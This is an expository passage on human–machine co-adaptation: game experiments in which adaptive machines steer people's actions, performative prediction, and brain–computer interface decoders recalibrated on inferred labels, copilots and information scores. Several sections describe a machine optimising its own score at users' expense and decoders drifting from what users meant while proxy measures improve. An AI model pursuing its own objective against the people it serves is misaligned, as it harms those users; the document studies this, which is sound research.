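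Twenty people played against a machine that adjusted m during each 40-second trial, closing a share α of the gap between m and h at every update. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of α from 0 to 1, twice each and in random order. At α = 0.003, the machine takes 231 updates to close half the gap, which is nearly four seconds if it updated as often as the software sampled the mouse, 60 times a second. At 0.3, it takes two updates. People's typical actions moved from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest setting to the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. With a fast machine, people see the effect of their moves after the machine has responded. When m follows at once, sliding the mouse moves the bar along c_H(h, h), and the lowest point they can find is 0.2. When m stands still, the lowest point is the best reply to the current m.

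The two ends of this range are easier tests because the participant only had to find the minimum of a curve in one variable. At α = 0 the researchers fixed the machine at −0.2, its action at the Nash equilibrium, and at α = 1 the machine copied h. Only the five settings in between had two learners, and there the typical actions lay between the two equilibria. If participants had followed the slope of their own cost with m held fixed, the machine's speed would not have changed where the pair settled, so they must have allowed, knowingly or not, for a machine that moved with them.

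Another twenty people faced a machine that built a model of them. In each pair of trials, it played the straight-line rule m = L·h plus a constant, changing only the constant. From the change in the person's actions between the two trials, it estimated how h responds to m, then switched to the rule that would be best if that estimate were right. By design, the first estimate was that people don't respond at all, which gives L = 1. People who play optimally against that rule move h down by 0.2 for each unit that m rises, and the machine's best response is a slope of about 1.17. The new slope changes how people respond, and the process repeats. In theory, the sequence ends at a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, where each side's belief about the other is correct, with a slope of about 1.35. Over ten rounds, the machine's rules shifted significantly towards this equilibrium, but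 people's actions did not shift significantly. The person does better there than at the Stackelberg equilibrium, while the machine's cost more than doubles, so modelling the person accurately leaves the machine worse off in this game.

The machine did much better when it experimented on people instead of modelling them. With twenty more participants, it played m = L·h in one trial and a slightly different slope in the next, compared its own cost in the two, and moved L in the direction that lowered the cost. When the machine plays m = L·h, the slope of the person's cost at h = 0 is 2/15 − (22/75)L, which is zero at L = 5/11. At that value of L, the person's best move is to do nothing, which puts both players exactly at the machine's optimum. Reducing L from 1 to 0.8 already lowers the machine's cost from 0.020 to 0.009 and raises the person's from 0.080 to 0.089, if the person responds perfectly.

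Over ten rounds, people's actions moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum, and by the end the machine's cost was not significantly above its minimum. The slopes had not quite reached 5/11. With twenty people per experiment, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that a pair reached a particular point, but the direction of movement is clear in each experiment. Participants were still choosing their best actions for the costs they saw. The lowest cost available to them was 0.096, and the bar's height, which was the square root of the cost, had grown by only about a tenth. The machine's score improved while success on the reference measure fell, which is the pattern of drift from intent. However, the experimenters built in the conflict, and nobody meant c_M to represent what people wanted. Chasnov and colleagues published the work in *Scientific Reports*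 in August 2025.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) followed up by extending the game to two-dimensional actions, with 30 people for each version. In one version, a circle grew or shrank with the person's current cost. Again, machines that adapted faster moved people from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium and lowered people's costs. The machine's own cost was lowest, close to zero, at a middle rate of 0.01, because the researchers had chosen parameters that put its optimum halfway between the two equilibria. An engineer tuning the learning rate to minimize the machine's cost would therefore have picked 0.01 and left people worse off than a faster rate would have, even with no steering algorithm involved.

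In the other version, a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor showed what the person's cost would be at nearby positions. People who saw the dots ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, which is the worse one for them. This is probably because the dots showed costs for the machine's current m. They guided people towards the best reply to that m, which is the wrong choice when the machine reacts quickly. However, the software ran at 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the dots. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, it was 2.5 times slower with the dots, and people end up closer to Nash with slower machines anyway. The display and the speed could each account for some of the shift.

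In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had two people perform movement tasks with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to. Most pairs ended at the Nash solution. Individuals who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution. The human motor system could therefore reach the better outcome, but the pairs lacked a single learner serving both players' interests. An interface designer can supply something like that learner, but only if the decoder's objective includes the user's.

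That requires an estimate of the user's cost function, which the machines in the bar experiments never made. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a controller that applies forces at the wrist, estimates how the person weighs the terms in their cost function, and adjusts its assistance to match. Twenty participants alternated between two-minute trials with this help and one-minute trials without it. For a representative participant, the estimate rose and levelled off within about 20 seconds. The paper calls the result an *apparent* Nash equilibrium, which is sensible because a steady estimate could still be wrong.

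### Effort in the forearm experiment

Madduri's experiment on the forearm-controlled cursor lies between the last two situations. Volunteer and decoder share the tracking error, but each also has a cost of its own, because muscles tire and the decoder's score includes the penalty λ on large entries. A model with a single electrode shows what to expect. Let the person multiply the intended velocity by E and the decoder multiply the signal by D, so that perfect tracking means DE = 1. Then

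person's cost = (1 − DE)² + λ_E·E²

decoder's cost = (1 − DE)² + λ_D·D²

Here λ_E is how much the person minds effort, which nobody can read off directly. Setting the derivatives to zero gives an equilibrium at

DE = 1 − √(λ_E·λ_D), with D/E = √(λ_E/λ_D)

With both penalties at 0.01, E and D are both about 1 and the cursor moves 1% too slowly. Raising the decoder's penalty tenfold lowers D to 0.55 and raises E to 1.75, and the cursor then moves 3% too slowly. The person works 75% harder to get almost the same result. Tracking error would hardly change, because the two sides can divide the work in many ways and still get DE close to 1.

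Volunteers behaved much as a model of this kind predicts. The tenfold penalty changed the size of their encoders and left tracking about the same, though those sizes are estimates from closed-loop recordings, and researchers dispute what such estimates identify. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a slightly different title, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues presented the method as a way to predict and influence where a user and a decoder end up. Gillam quotes Burden, one of the paper's senior researchers, on a use in rehabilitation, where an interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction. That would benefit a patient who wants it, but a wristband whose designers set the penalty without considering effort could tire its wearers by the same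 mechanism while their tracking scores stayed good.

The one-electrode model also has an equilibrium at E = D = 0, where the cursor never moves. Effort is wasted if the decoder ignores the signal, and using the signal does not help the decoder if the person makes no effort. When the penalties are modest, this equilibrium is unstable, so any small effort moves the pair away from it. When the product of the two penalties exceeds 1, it is the only equilibrium. The signs of E and D can also flip together, as in Merel's model, so a volunteer who pushes the opposite way can do equally well with an inverted decoder. Madduri found that the decoder's random starting values slightly influenced which encoder and decoder emerged but did not affect tracking, as one would expect if several codes are about equally good.

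Her thesis analyses the pair as a *potential game*, a game in which a single function goes down whenever either player lowers its own cost. In the one-electrode version that function is (1 − DE)² + λ_E·E² + λ_D·D². Two learners that take turns and accept only improvements cannot cycle, because every step lowers this function. Learners that move at the same time or act on old information have no such guarantee.

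The forearm decoder acted on old information, because it fitted each update to the previous 20 seconds and the volunteer may have changed strategy since. The faster blend moved the decoder three quarters of the way to that fit, and the slower blend moved it a quarter of the way. A bigger step towards an outdated fit does more harm, which is one plausible reason volunteers did better with the slower blend.

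A fast decoder can also leave the person with less to learn from. In the example of the 8 cm offset, if a volunteer corrects a tenth of the error between updates, they end up making 2.3 cm of the correction with a decoder rate of 0.25, but only 0.9 cm with a rate of 0.75. Madduri found that the rate did influence what volunteers learned. Orange's *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, an article from the telecoms company's magazine and not a research source, says more bluntly that a decoder that recalibrates too quickly hinders the user's own learning. If the problem is stale data, tracking should improve with a shorter update window, whereas if it is missing practice, a volunteer trained with the fast decoder should do worse when the decoder is frozen.

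Orsborn, the other senior researcher, told Gillam that their work may be the first in neural engineering to use game theory, and she made a weaker version of that claim about control theory. But *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) had already treated the encoder and decoder as two agents in a control problem, and in simulation their joint performance improved as both optimised. Madduri and her colleagues added an experiment with people instead of simulated users, and the results matched the predictions.

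### Stable, but best for nobody

Many learned systems update only every few months, when their developers collect new data on how people behave, fit a model and release it. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, a framework for models that change the behaviour they are meant to predict. For example, a traffic forecast can change traffic because drivers who believe it take another road. The framework distinguishes two properties that coincide when a model doesn't affect the data. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the behaviour it causes, so retraining doesn't change it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged after people have reacted to it.

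The bar game shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the machine starts at m = 0.7, the value that suits the person perfectly, and holds m constant until the person has found the best reply, h = m/3 − 2/15. It then retrains by choosing the m that would have been best for the behaviour it just recorded, which is m = h.

| Round | m | Person's reply h | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
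| 0 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.064 | 0.025 |
| 2 | −0.100 | −0.167 | 0.114 | 0.016 |
| 3 | −0.167 | −0.189 | 0.134 | 0.018 |
| Limit | −0.200 | −0.200 | 0.144 | 0.020 |

The process converges on the Nash equilibrium, which is the performatively stable point. Each retraining picks the m that scores best on the available data. The person's cost rises from zero to 0.144. After the second round the machine's cost rises too, because each retraining fits the previous round's behaviour and people then change their behaviour.

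Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point when behaviour reacts weakly enough to the model. Let ε measure how far behaviour moves for a unit change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how much the slope of the loss can change as the model or the behaviour shifts. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. In the bar game, ε is 1/3 and both γ and β are 1, so the condition holds. Each round cuts the distance from the stable point to a third of what it was, from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1. Perdomo and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the stable point can lie from the optimal one, but the two need not be the same.

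To find the performatively optimal m, substitute the person's reply into the machine's cost:

c_M = (5/18)m² + (2/45)m + 4/225

This is lowest at m = −0.08, where the machine's cost is 0.016 and the person's is 0.108. Both would be better off there than at the stable point, where their costs are 0.020 and 0.144. Retraining passed −0.08 between rounds 1 and 2 and continued until it settled at the stable point. After that, the machine's data would have given no reason to move back, because the best m for people who play h = −0.2 is −0.2.

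Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden explain in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that when a single learner stops improving and its state is stable, it has found at least a local optimum. A steady state does not guarantee this when the learner's objective depends on what other learners do. An engineer can therefore take a flat training curve as a sign of a local optimum only if users would have behaved the same way under a different model.

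To discover that −0.08 is better than −0.2, the machine would have to try values that look wrong on the data it has and see how people respond. It reached its own optimum this way when it varied the slope L. In this game, people are better off at the machine's optimum than at the stable point, with a cost of 0.096 against 0.144, but worse off than if they had led. Other cost functions could make the machine's optimum the worst of the three for the person. Experimenting on users gets a system out of a bad equilibrium, but the effect on users depends on how much of their cost its score includes.

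## Learning from guesses about what the person meant

A system can serve its user's goals only if its training data contain some record of them. In the laboratory, experimenters create that record by showing a target and asking the user to move the cursor to it. This is *supervised* recalibration, because the right answers come from outside the system. It requires someone who relies on an implant to stop tasks such as writing emails and move the cursor to targets, often every day. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to infer what the user was trying to do during ordinary use and retrain the decoder on those guesses. Each guess is an *inferred label*, which engineering papers usually call a pseudo-label. But every method of producing these labels assumes something about how people behave, and the decoder learns that assumption too.

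### Straight lines to a known target

Even with a target on the screen, researchers don't know which way the user is trying to push the cursor at each moment. They can record the arm movements of a user who can move and treat those as the intention, but *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* points out that they have to infer the intention of a paralysed user.

The review *Human motor decoding from neural signals* describes one successful solution, ReFIT, which Gilja and colleagues published in 2012. ReFIT assumes that the user always means to move towards the target, even when the decoder sends the cursor somewhere else. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* gives the two rules that follow from this. While the cursor is outside the target, the software keeps the recorded speed but rotates the direction to point straight at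 the target. Once the cursor is inside, the software sets the velocity to zero, because the user presumably wants to stop. If g is the target, p the cursor's position and v its recorded velocity, then

label = ‖v‖·(g − p)/‖g − p‖ outside the target

label = 0 inside the target

Suppose the target is 10 cm to the right and the cursor moves 3 cm right and 4 cm up in a second. Its speed is 5 cm/s, so the label is 5 cm/s straight to the right. The software then refits the decoder to produce these labels from the neural activity recorded at the same moments.

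*Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* reports that this second round of training improved on the original neural-network decoder by 35%, measured on three days with two monkeys. The gain was smaller in *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter*, where the monkeys mainly got better at stopping. According to that paper, nobody fully understands why the method works. The gain may have been smaller because neurons involved in finger movement also respond to the fingers' position, and ReFIT corrects only velocity.

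ReFIT infers the path but still needs someone to supply the goal g, so it cannot run while a person is browsing the web.

### Working back from a click

Retrospective target inference, or RTI, gets the destination from the user's own selections. Jarosiewicz and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for people with tetraplegia who typed on a virtual keyboard. Wilson and colleagues, who reimplemented it, describe steps along these lines:

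1. The user selects something, either by clicking or by holding the cursor over it for a set time.
2. The software takes the cursor's position at that moment as the intended target.
3. It goes back over a fixed stretch of time before the selection and labels each moment with the line from the cursor to that target.
4. It discards moments when the cursor was already very close to the target, when the selection was about to happen, or when the cursor was not getting any closer.
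5. It refits the decoder to the labels that remain.

The method needs no prompts, but it learns nothing while the user reads a page or hovers over a menu without selecting anything. It also gives every label the same weight. If the user hits the wrong key, the software labels the preceding seconds as an attempt to reach that key.

### A probability for every square of the screen

Wilson and colleagues wanted to use the cursor's whole path and know how far to trust each guess. Their method, PRI-T (probabilistic retrospective inference of targets), is a *hidden Markov model*. Such a model describes a hidden state, which changes over time and can't be observed directly, through observations that depend on it.

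The hidden state is the target's position. Wilson and colleagues divide the screen into a 20 × 20 grid of 400 possible targets. Every 20 milliseconds, the target either stays where it is, with probability 0.999, or jumps to one of the other 399 squares, all equally likely. On average, a target stays in the same square for 20 seconds. Trials in the study lasted around a second, so the model changes its estimate of the target only when the cursor's movement gives strong evidence.

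The observations are the cursor's position and velocity. If the user is aiming at a particular square, the cursor should mostly head towards it. The model expresses this with a von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle. If θ is the angle between the cursor's heading and the direction of the square, the probability of that heading is proportional to

exp(κ·cos θ)

The larger κ is, the more closely headings cluster around the right direction. Near the target, a tiny movement can swing the angle a long way, so κ shrinks with the distance d:

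κ(d) = κ₀/(1 + exp(−β(d − d₀)))

Suppose that κ is 0.5 and the cursor is heading straight for square A, while square B is equally far away but at a right angle to the cursor's path. Each reading is then about 1.65 times as likely if A is the target as if B is. Ten readings, which take a fifth of a second, favour A by 148 to 1. The model treats these readings as independent evidence, but smoothing makes neighbouring velocities alike, so the model is probably overconfident.

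Two standard algorithms then go over the whole recording. One, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the most likely sequence of targets, Ĥ. The other gives the probability of every square at every moment, taking into account what the cursor did before and afterwards. PRI-T squares the highest of these probabilities to get a confidence weight w, and refits the decoder by minimising

Σ w·‖(Ĥ − p) − D·x‖²

A moment when the most likely square has probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, nine times the 0.09 given to a moment when that probability is 0.3. The software can also use clicks as evidence, but it doesn't need them. It can infer the target from the cursor alone and never uses the neural activity, so the same method could in principle work with muscle signals or scalp recordings.

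### How fast one man's signals drifted

Wilson and colleagues measured sensor drift in 73 sessions over five years with participant T5, a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury. He had two 96-electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand.

T5's signals changed in two ways. First, their baseline shifted, which pushes the cursor steadily in one direction. The researchers divided the strength of this unwanted push by the strength of the push T5 produced when he was far from the target and trying hardest. The ratio averaged 0.24 later in the same session. When they applied a decoder to a session one or two weeks later, the median ratio was about 0.79, which they consider high enough to make control almost impossible. Software can largely remove this error by subtracting a running average.

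In the second change, which is harder to deal with, individual channels came to respond to different directions of movement. The researchers fitted separate decoders to different sessions and measured the angle between their weights, where 0° means identical readouts and 90° means nothing in common. The median angle was 41° within a session and 71° after one to two weeks. Over the same gap, the share of variance a decoder explained (R²) fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

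T5 may be unusual. Card and colleagues found that the pattern of speech-related activity across electrodes stayed similar for more than 18 months on three of the four arrays in the man with the speech implant. However, they measured how strongly each electrode responded to attempted speech, which is weak evidence about the direction-specific tuning needed to control a cursor.

### Sixty simulated days

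Besides relabelling, a decoder can handle drift by *distribution matching*, which ignores the user's intentions and looks for a transformation that makes today's neural signals, as a whole, resemble those from the day the decoder was trained. Wilson and colleagues tested one version, subspace alignment, most thoroughly. It reduces the activity of all the channels to a few combined dimensions, then finds the rotation that lines up today's dimensions with the old ones.

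On pairs of recorded sessions that were not too far apart, PRI-T, subspace alignment and a neural-network version of distribution matching all had a median score of around 90% of what supervised recalibration achieved, compared with 78% for baseline correction alone. All of them failed on pairs that were far apart. The researchers concluded that a decoder would have to recalibrate in small steps, each building on the last.

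They tested this in a simulation, because no participant could have repeated the same two months so many times. The simulated tuning kept 91% of its overlap from one day to the next, so its overlap with the first day fell to 0.52 after a week and 0.06 after a month, in line with the drift in T5's recordings. The simulated user had up to 10 seconds to reach each target, and each method recalibrated on 400 seconds of data a day. They ran each method 200 times, and the table gives the average time per target on day 60.

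| Decoder | Adjusted from day 0 in one step | Adjusted every day, building on the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 9.57 s | n/a |
| Supervised | n/a | 1.54 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |
| RTI | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| Subspace alignment | 8.58 s | about twice the supervised time |

With daily updates, PRI-T and RTI did not differ significantly from a decoder given the true targets. Subspace alignment was slower on average and lost control completely in some runs.

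The simulation favours target inference because its artificial user pushes towards the target at every time step, which is the same assumption used to infer the labels. The results therefore show that the methods can follow drifting signals when this assumption about intent is correct, but not what happens when it is wrong.

Wilson and colleagues then tested PRI-T with T5 himself over 28 days. He moved the cursor to randomly placed targets, alternating between PRI-T, subspace alignment and a fixed decoder with baseline correction. The software running PRI-T never received the target positions, so time to target was a proper reference measure. PRI-T consistently performed best. In a separate test in the second week, without cursor feedback, its output correlated with the true direction 81% better than subspace alignment's. The drift was less regular than in the simulation. With the fixed decoder,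 T5 needed 6.83 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.61 on day 28, presumably because his neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern.

But this result comes from one man, and the comparison was uneven because PRI-T built on its own previous update each time, while subspace alignment always went back to day 0. The claim that alignment fails even with small daily steps therefore depends on the simulation.

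### Why the user's corrections repair the decoder

Subspace alignment fails because it has nothing outside the signals to check its estimates against. If T5's activity forms a roughly circular cloud when he pushes in all directions equally, rotating the cloud by 30° barely changes it, so an algorithm that compares only the shapes cannot determine how far the cloud has turned. It therefore gets each day's rotation slightly wrong, and each new estimate builds on the previous day's error. If the daily errors are independent and typically 5°, they add up to about 39° after 60 days (5 × √60).

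Target inference has a fixed reference point because the person can see the screen. Suppose the decoder has drifted and the cursor always moves 30° to the left of where the user pushes. The user keeps re-aiming at the target, so the cursor curves towards it and travels about 15% further than it would in a straight line. At 60° the path is twice as long, and at 90° the cursor circles the target and never arrives. If the cursor does arrive, the software can infer the target and calculate how far off the cursor's direction was at each moment. Refitting the decoder then removes the error, including any left over from previous weeks.

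Wilson and colleagues demonstrated this by running subspace alignment in simulation until the decoder was at least 70° off, then switching methods for five days. Continued alignment at best avoided adding new errors, however much data it had, whereas PRI-T and RTI reduced the error far below its starting point. Wilson and colleagues give the same explanation for PRI-T's failure on old recordings, in which the user is reacting to whichever decoder was running at the time and cannot correct the mistakes of the one being tested.

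If this explanation is right, inferred labels should lose their advantage when users get no feedback. *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration* (Ma, Jiang and Nazarpour, 2025) describes an experiment that tests this, though it was designed for another purpose. Twenty-eight people made six hand gestures over two days while electrodes recorded their forearm muscles, and they never saw the decoder's output. A decoder personalised with one example of each gesture was right 76.7% of the time. Retraining it on labels inferred by grouping similar signals raised this to 85.4%, while using distribution matching instead raised it to 87.0%. This ranking of the two methods is the reverse of the one in Wilson's simulation, but two days is too short for errors to compound much, and the matching method also kept training on the labelled examples, which gave it a reference point.

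### When the person is not aiming at anything

People using a computer aren't always trying to move the cursor somewhere. Wilson and colleagues looked at three sessions in which a second participant, T11, used his implant to write emails, browse the web and read e-books. They trained decoders on this everyday use and tested them on separate tasks with known targets. With less than about 20 minutes of training data, PRI-T generally did better than RTI. More data narrowed PRI-T's gap to a decoder trained on the true targets but did not close it.

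Two results show how much the assumption about aiming matters. PRI-T's confidence weights improved the decoders fitted to T5's recordings but worsened those fitted to T11's. The researchers also had to shrink the labels to match the cursor's speed, so that moments when T11 was hardly moving the cursor counted for little. This greatly improved T11's results, with no comparable gain for T5, probably because T5 always had a target to chase.

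The assumption could cause errors for someone whose goal is not a point on the screen. Suppose Nadia draws with her cursor. She traces a semicircle from left to right, over the top, and clicks to lift the pen at the end. RTI takes the end of the curve as her target throughout. At the start she is pushing straight up while the label points right, an error of 90°. The error is 45° at the top of the curve and reaches zero only at the end. All these errors are clockwise, so a decoder trained on them learns to turn her pushes clockwise. If she draws as many curves the other way, the errors cancel on average and leave only noise. Otherwise, the decoder drifts from her intent: its output matches the inferred labels more and more closely while her drawings get worse. PRI-T could follow her curve by moving the target along it, but at its usual setting such jumps are very improbable.

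The cursor studies measured pointing, where this problem cannot arise. There, a good fit to the inferred labels gives some indication of real performance. When Wilson and colleagues compared settings of PRI-T, the settings that best explained the cursor's path also tended to produce better decoders, with an average correlation of 0.50.

Another approach avoids guessing what the person wants on any particular occasion. Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from label proportions in brain-computer interfaces*, worked with a speller in which letters flash on a screen and the brain responds differently when the letter the user is watching lights up. They arranged the flashes in two kinds of sequence. In the first, every letter lights up in 3 of 8 flashes, and in the second, in 2 of 18. The software doesn't know which flashes contained the user's letter, but it knows the proportions,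 so the average response to each kind of sequence is

μ₁ = (3/8)·μ(watched) + (5/8)·μ(other)

μ₂ = (2/18)·μ(watched) + (16/18)·μ(other)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives μ(watched) = 3.37·μ₁ − 2.37·μ₂. With enough data, the estimate converges on the true value if the readings are independent and the brain responds the same way in both kinds of sequence. Thirteen people spelled 84.5% of characters correctly with no calibration. The designers built the proportions into the display, so users' habits cannot change them. The method still requires the user to be spelling, because if they look out of the window, no flash contains a watched letter and the known proportions are wrong.

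### Sentences that read well

Speech and handwriting implants have no targets on the screen, but their language models can use regular patterns in language. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) uses these patterns to recalibrate a handwriting implant with a method called CORP. Language models correct the decoded text, and the software continually retrains the decoder to produce the corrected version, without interrupting the user. CORP plays the same role as PRI-T but uses likely sentences instead of likely targets.

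Its weakness is that people sometimes mean unlikely things. Suppose that a woman tries to write "Marek is coming", and that the neural evidence favours "Marek" over "Mark" by 4 to 1. If the language model considers "Mark" 100 times as likely in that sentence, the combined odds are 25 to 1 for "Mark", and the screen shows "Mark is coming". If the system retrains on that sentence, the decoder learns that her neural activity for "Marek" means "Mark". If this reduces the neural evidence to even odds, the system will favour "Mark" by 100 to 1 the next time. She can see the mistake, as a cursor user can, but the decoder will not correct it unless her reaction is included in the training data.

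In their review *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn that language priors can dominate the neural evidence, particularly in systems that decode high-level units such as meanings. They argue that developers should treat labels as design choices, not ground truth. The review gives no measurement of how often a prior overrides what a user meant.

Most of the relevant numbers come from *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the first eight months that the man with the speech implant used it. The raw phoneme error rate counts wrong speech sounds before any language model is applied, so it measures what he and the decoder achieve together. The word error rate, which the researchers use as an estimate of overall communication accuracy, includes the language models' contribution.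 It also depends on the size of the vocabulary. On the first day, with only 50 possible words, 0.44% of words were wrong. On the second day, with 125,000 possible words and more training data, 9.8% were wrong. The rate fell to 2.5% by the fifteenth session.

In conversation, the researchers often could not tell what he had meant. They established the intended words for 925 of 1,189 early sentences (77.8%) by asking him, looking at the context and examining the decoder's estimates of the speech sounds. The word error rate on those sentences was 3.7%. It could not be calculated for the other 264, because their intended words were unknown. In the one session where he confirmed every sentence, the error rate was 2.5%, but that session had only 43 sentences.

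The later study by Card and colleagues used the participant's own confirmations as labels for everyday sentences, a more cautious approach than CORP's. He rated 53.3% of his 183,060 sentences as correct straight away and corrected another 12.9% himself. He rated a further 26.1% "mostly correct", which he took to mean that about two thirds of the words were right. One of these was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which is grammatical and would have given a listener no reason to doubt it.

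Confirmation keeps most false labels out, but it also affects which sentences the decoder learns from. At most two thirds of his sentences could become training data this way. The decoder has most to learn from the sentences it gets badly wrong, and these drop out unless he repairs them. If they tend to contain unusual names or topics, the decoder will improve mainly on what it already does well. The software sets aside a third of new sentences and keeps an update only if it does better on them, but these sentences have the same kind of label, so the check also misses the ones that dropped out.

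Prompted sentences are also an easier test than everyday use, as Card and colleagues acknowledge. His own sentences averaged 10.7 words. At the 96.5% word accuracy he reached on prompted sentences with silent speech, about 68% of sentences that long would be completely right if word errors were independent. Variation in sentence length and clustered errors would both raise that share. He rated 53.3% as correct. Strict rating, tiredness or earlier versions of the decoder may explain part of the difference, but some of it probably reflects what he chose to say without prompts.

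### Copilots that act on a guess

Some systems use the guess immediately, to help carry out the action. In 2025, Lee and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* a brain–computer interface with what they call an AI copilot. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a neural network and a Kalman filter estimate the user's intended movement, the decoder adapts during use, and the copilot shares control of the device. Healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot as without it, and one paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. He also used a robotic arm to pick up and place objects with a 93% success rate, a task he could not complete without the copilot.

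The benefit to him is real, and the targets in such a task make a good reference measure. But the success rate also depends on the decoder and the copilot, so it cannot by itself show how much each contributed. When the possible goals are few and known, the user's signal may only have to choose between them while the copilot does the reaching. A larger gain for the participant who got less done unaided would be consistent with this, though one person is weak evidence. The review lists environments with unknown targets, where a copilot would find it hardest to guess the user's goal, as a subject for future research.

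Copilots also interfere with the evidence that keeps target inference honest. A simple way to share control is to blend the two commands:

v = (1 − γ)·v(person) + γ·v(copilot)

Suppose γ is 0.8 and the copilot steers the arm towards a cup while the person wants the glass beside it. If the person pushes at a right angle to the copilot's path with equal force, the arm turns by only 14°. If the person pushes straight back, the arm still moves towards the cup at 60% of full speed. PRI-T would use this movement to label the cup as the person's goal and would train the decoder on that label.

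Designers can avoid this by inferring intent from the person's own decoded command, before blending in the copilot's. That helps only while people keep resisting the copilot. Someone who has learned that the arm will go to the cup regardless may stop resisting and drink from the cup, and the recording will contain no correction for the decoder to learn from.

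## Scores of information and accuracy

Inferred labels depend on a guess about what the person wanted at a particular moment. Some researchers avoid the guess by scoring a property of the signal itself. One is *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A more familiar one is accuracy, the share of prompted commands that a decoder identifies correctly. Researchers can calculate either score without asking the person whether things went well, but either can rise while the person gets no more of what they want.

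### Training an interface without knowing the task

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) set out to train an interface without labels, ratings or any information about the user's task. The title comes from a thought experiment about aliens who want us to do something and send messages we can't read. A practical counterpart is a person steering a robot arm with their gaze. At each step, the person sees the state of the world, s, and gives a command, x. The interface turns the command into an action, which leads to a new state, s′.

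The method assumes that people give less noisy commands when an interface is more intuitive. On a familiar keyboard, someone who wants an "a" presses the same key every time. If the keys are scrambled, the same person hunts, guesses and presses wrong keys.

To turn this into a score, Reddy and colleagues used entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. H(x) is the entropy of the commands, so four equally common commands have an entropy of 2 bits. H(x | s) is the uncertainty that remains about the command once the state is known. The information that passes from the command to the next state is

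I(x; s′ | s) = H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′)

This measures control, but it does not measure whether the control is intuitive. Scrambling the keyboard leaves it unchanged, because each key still types exactly one letter. So Reddy and colleagues added the information that passes from the state to the command:

I(s; x) = H(x) − H(x | s)

This grows as commands become more predictable from what the person sees. It includes H(x) because an interface could otherwise score well by frustrating people until they gave the same command every time. The two quantities add up to

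R = H(x) − H(x | s) + H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′) = I(x; (s, s′))

The noise that motivated the method, H(x | s), appears in the sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The score penalises only the noise that remains when both states are known. If the next state always reveals which key the person pressed, that noise is zero and the score equals H(x), the variety of the commands. Someone pressing keys at random on a working keyboard would then get the highest possible score.

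Nobody can calculate R exactly, because that would require knowing how the person chooses commands. Reddy and colleagues estimated it with a neural network that learns to distinguish real pairs of command and outcome from shuffled ones. They trained the network for only 1,000 steps to avoid making users wait, and found this good enough for ranking interfaces. The interface starts out random. The person tries to use it ten times, then the software estimates R and uses a statistical model of the scores so far to select the next interface to try.

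### How well the score tracked success

Reddy and colleagues first tested the score on about 540,000 time steps of recordings from four earlier studies. Participants had typed by looking at one of eight buttons, moved a simulated robot arm with their gaze to flip a switch or reach a bottle, or played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The recordings included how well people had done, so the score could be compared with their actual success. The average rank correlation between score and success was 0.43, where 1 means that both rank the interfaces in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The score predicted success in four of the five datasets. In all five, the type of interface with the highest average score also had the highest average success, but some datasets had only two or three conditions to compare.

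One lander dataset at first gave the opposite result, a strong negative correlation. In that study a software assistant helped players by stopping them from crashing, which meant ignoring many of their commands. An ignored command has little effect on the next moment, so the players who had help scored low. But a player who hasn't crashed can still influence where the lander ends up. Reddy and colleagues therefore replaced the next state with a state Δ steps later:

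I(x; (s, s with a delay of Δ))

The correlation stayed negative at small values of Δ but became positive when the researchers set Δ to 1,000 steps, the longest a game could last. They also used the long delay for the bottle task, and the average of 0.43 appears to include both changes.

An algorithm that maximised the one-step score on this game would have favoured the interface that obeyed every command and let users crash. Reddy and colleagues noticed this because they had the true results, which their method is meant to work without. They describe the choice of delay as the main limit on the method's generality, because someone has to know in advance whether the user is trying to control the next moment or the end of the game.

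The researchers then used the score to train an interface. Twelve people moved a cursor to targets with a mouse, while the software rotated their movements by an angle they didn't know. Each person used five random rotations and, in a separate phase, up to 30 rotations chosen by the algorithm, with ten attempts at each. The order of the phases varied between people to cancel out practice and fatigue. The score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, measured as the negative of the average distance to the target. Within half an hour, the learned interfaces were far better than random ones.

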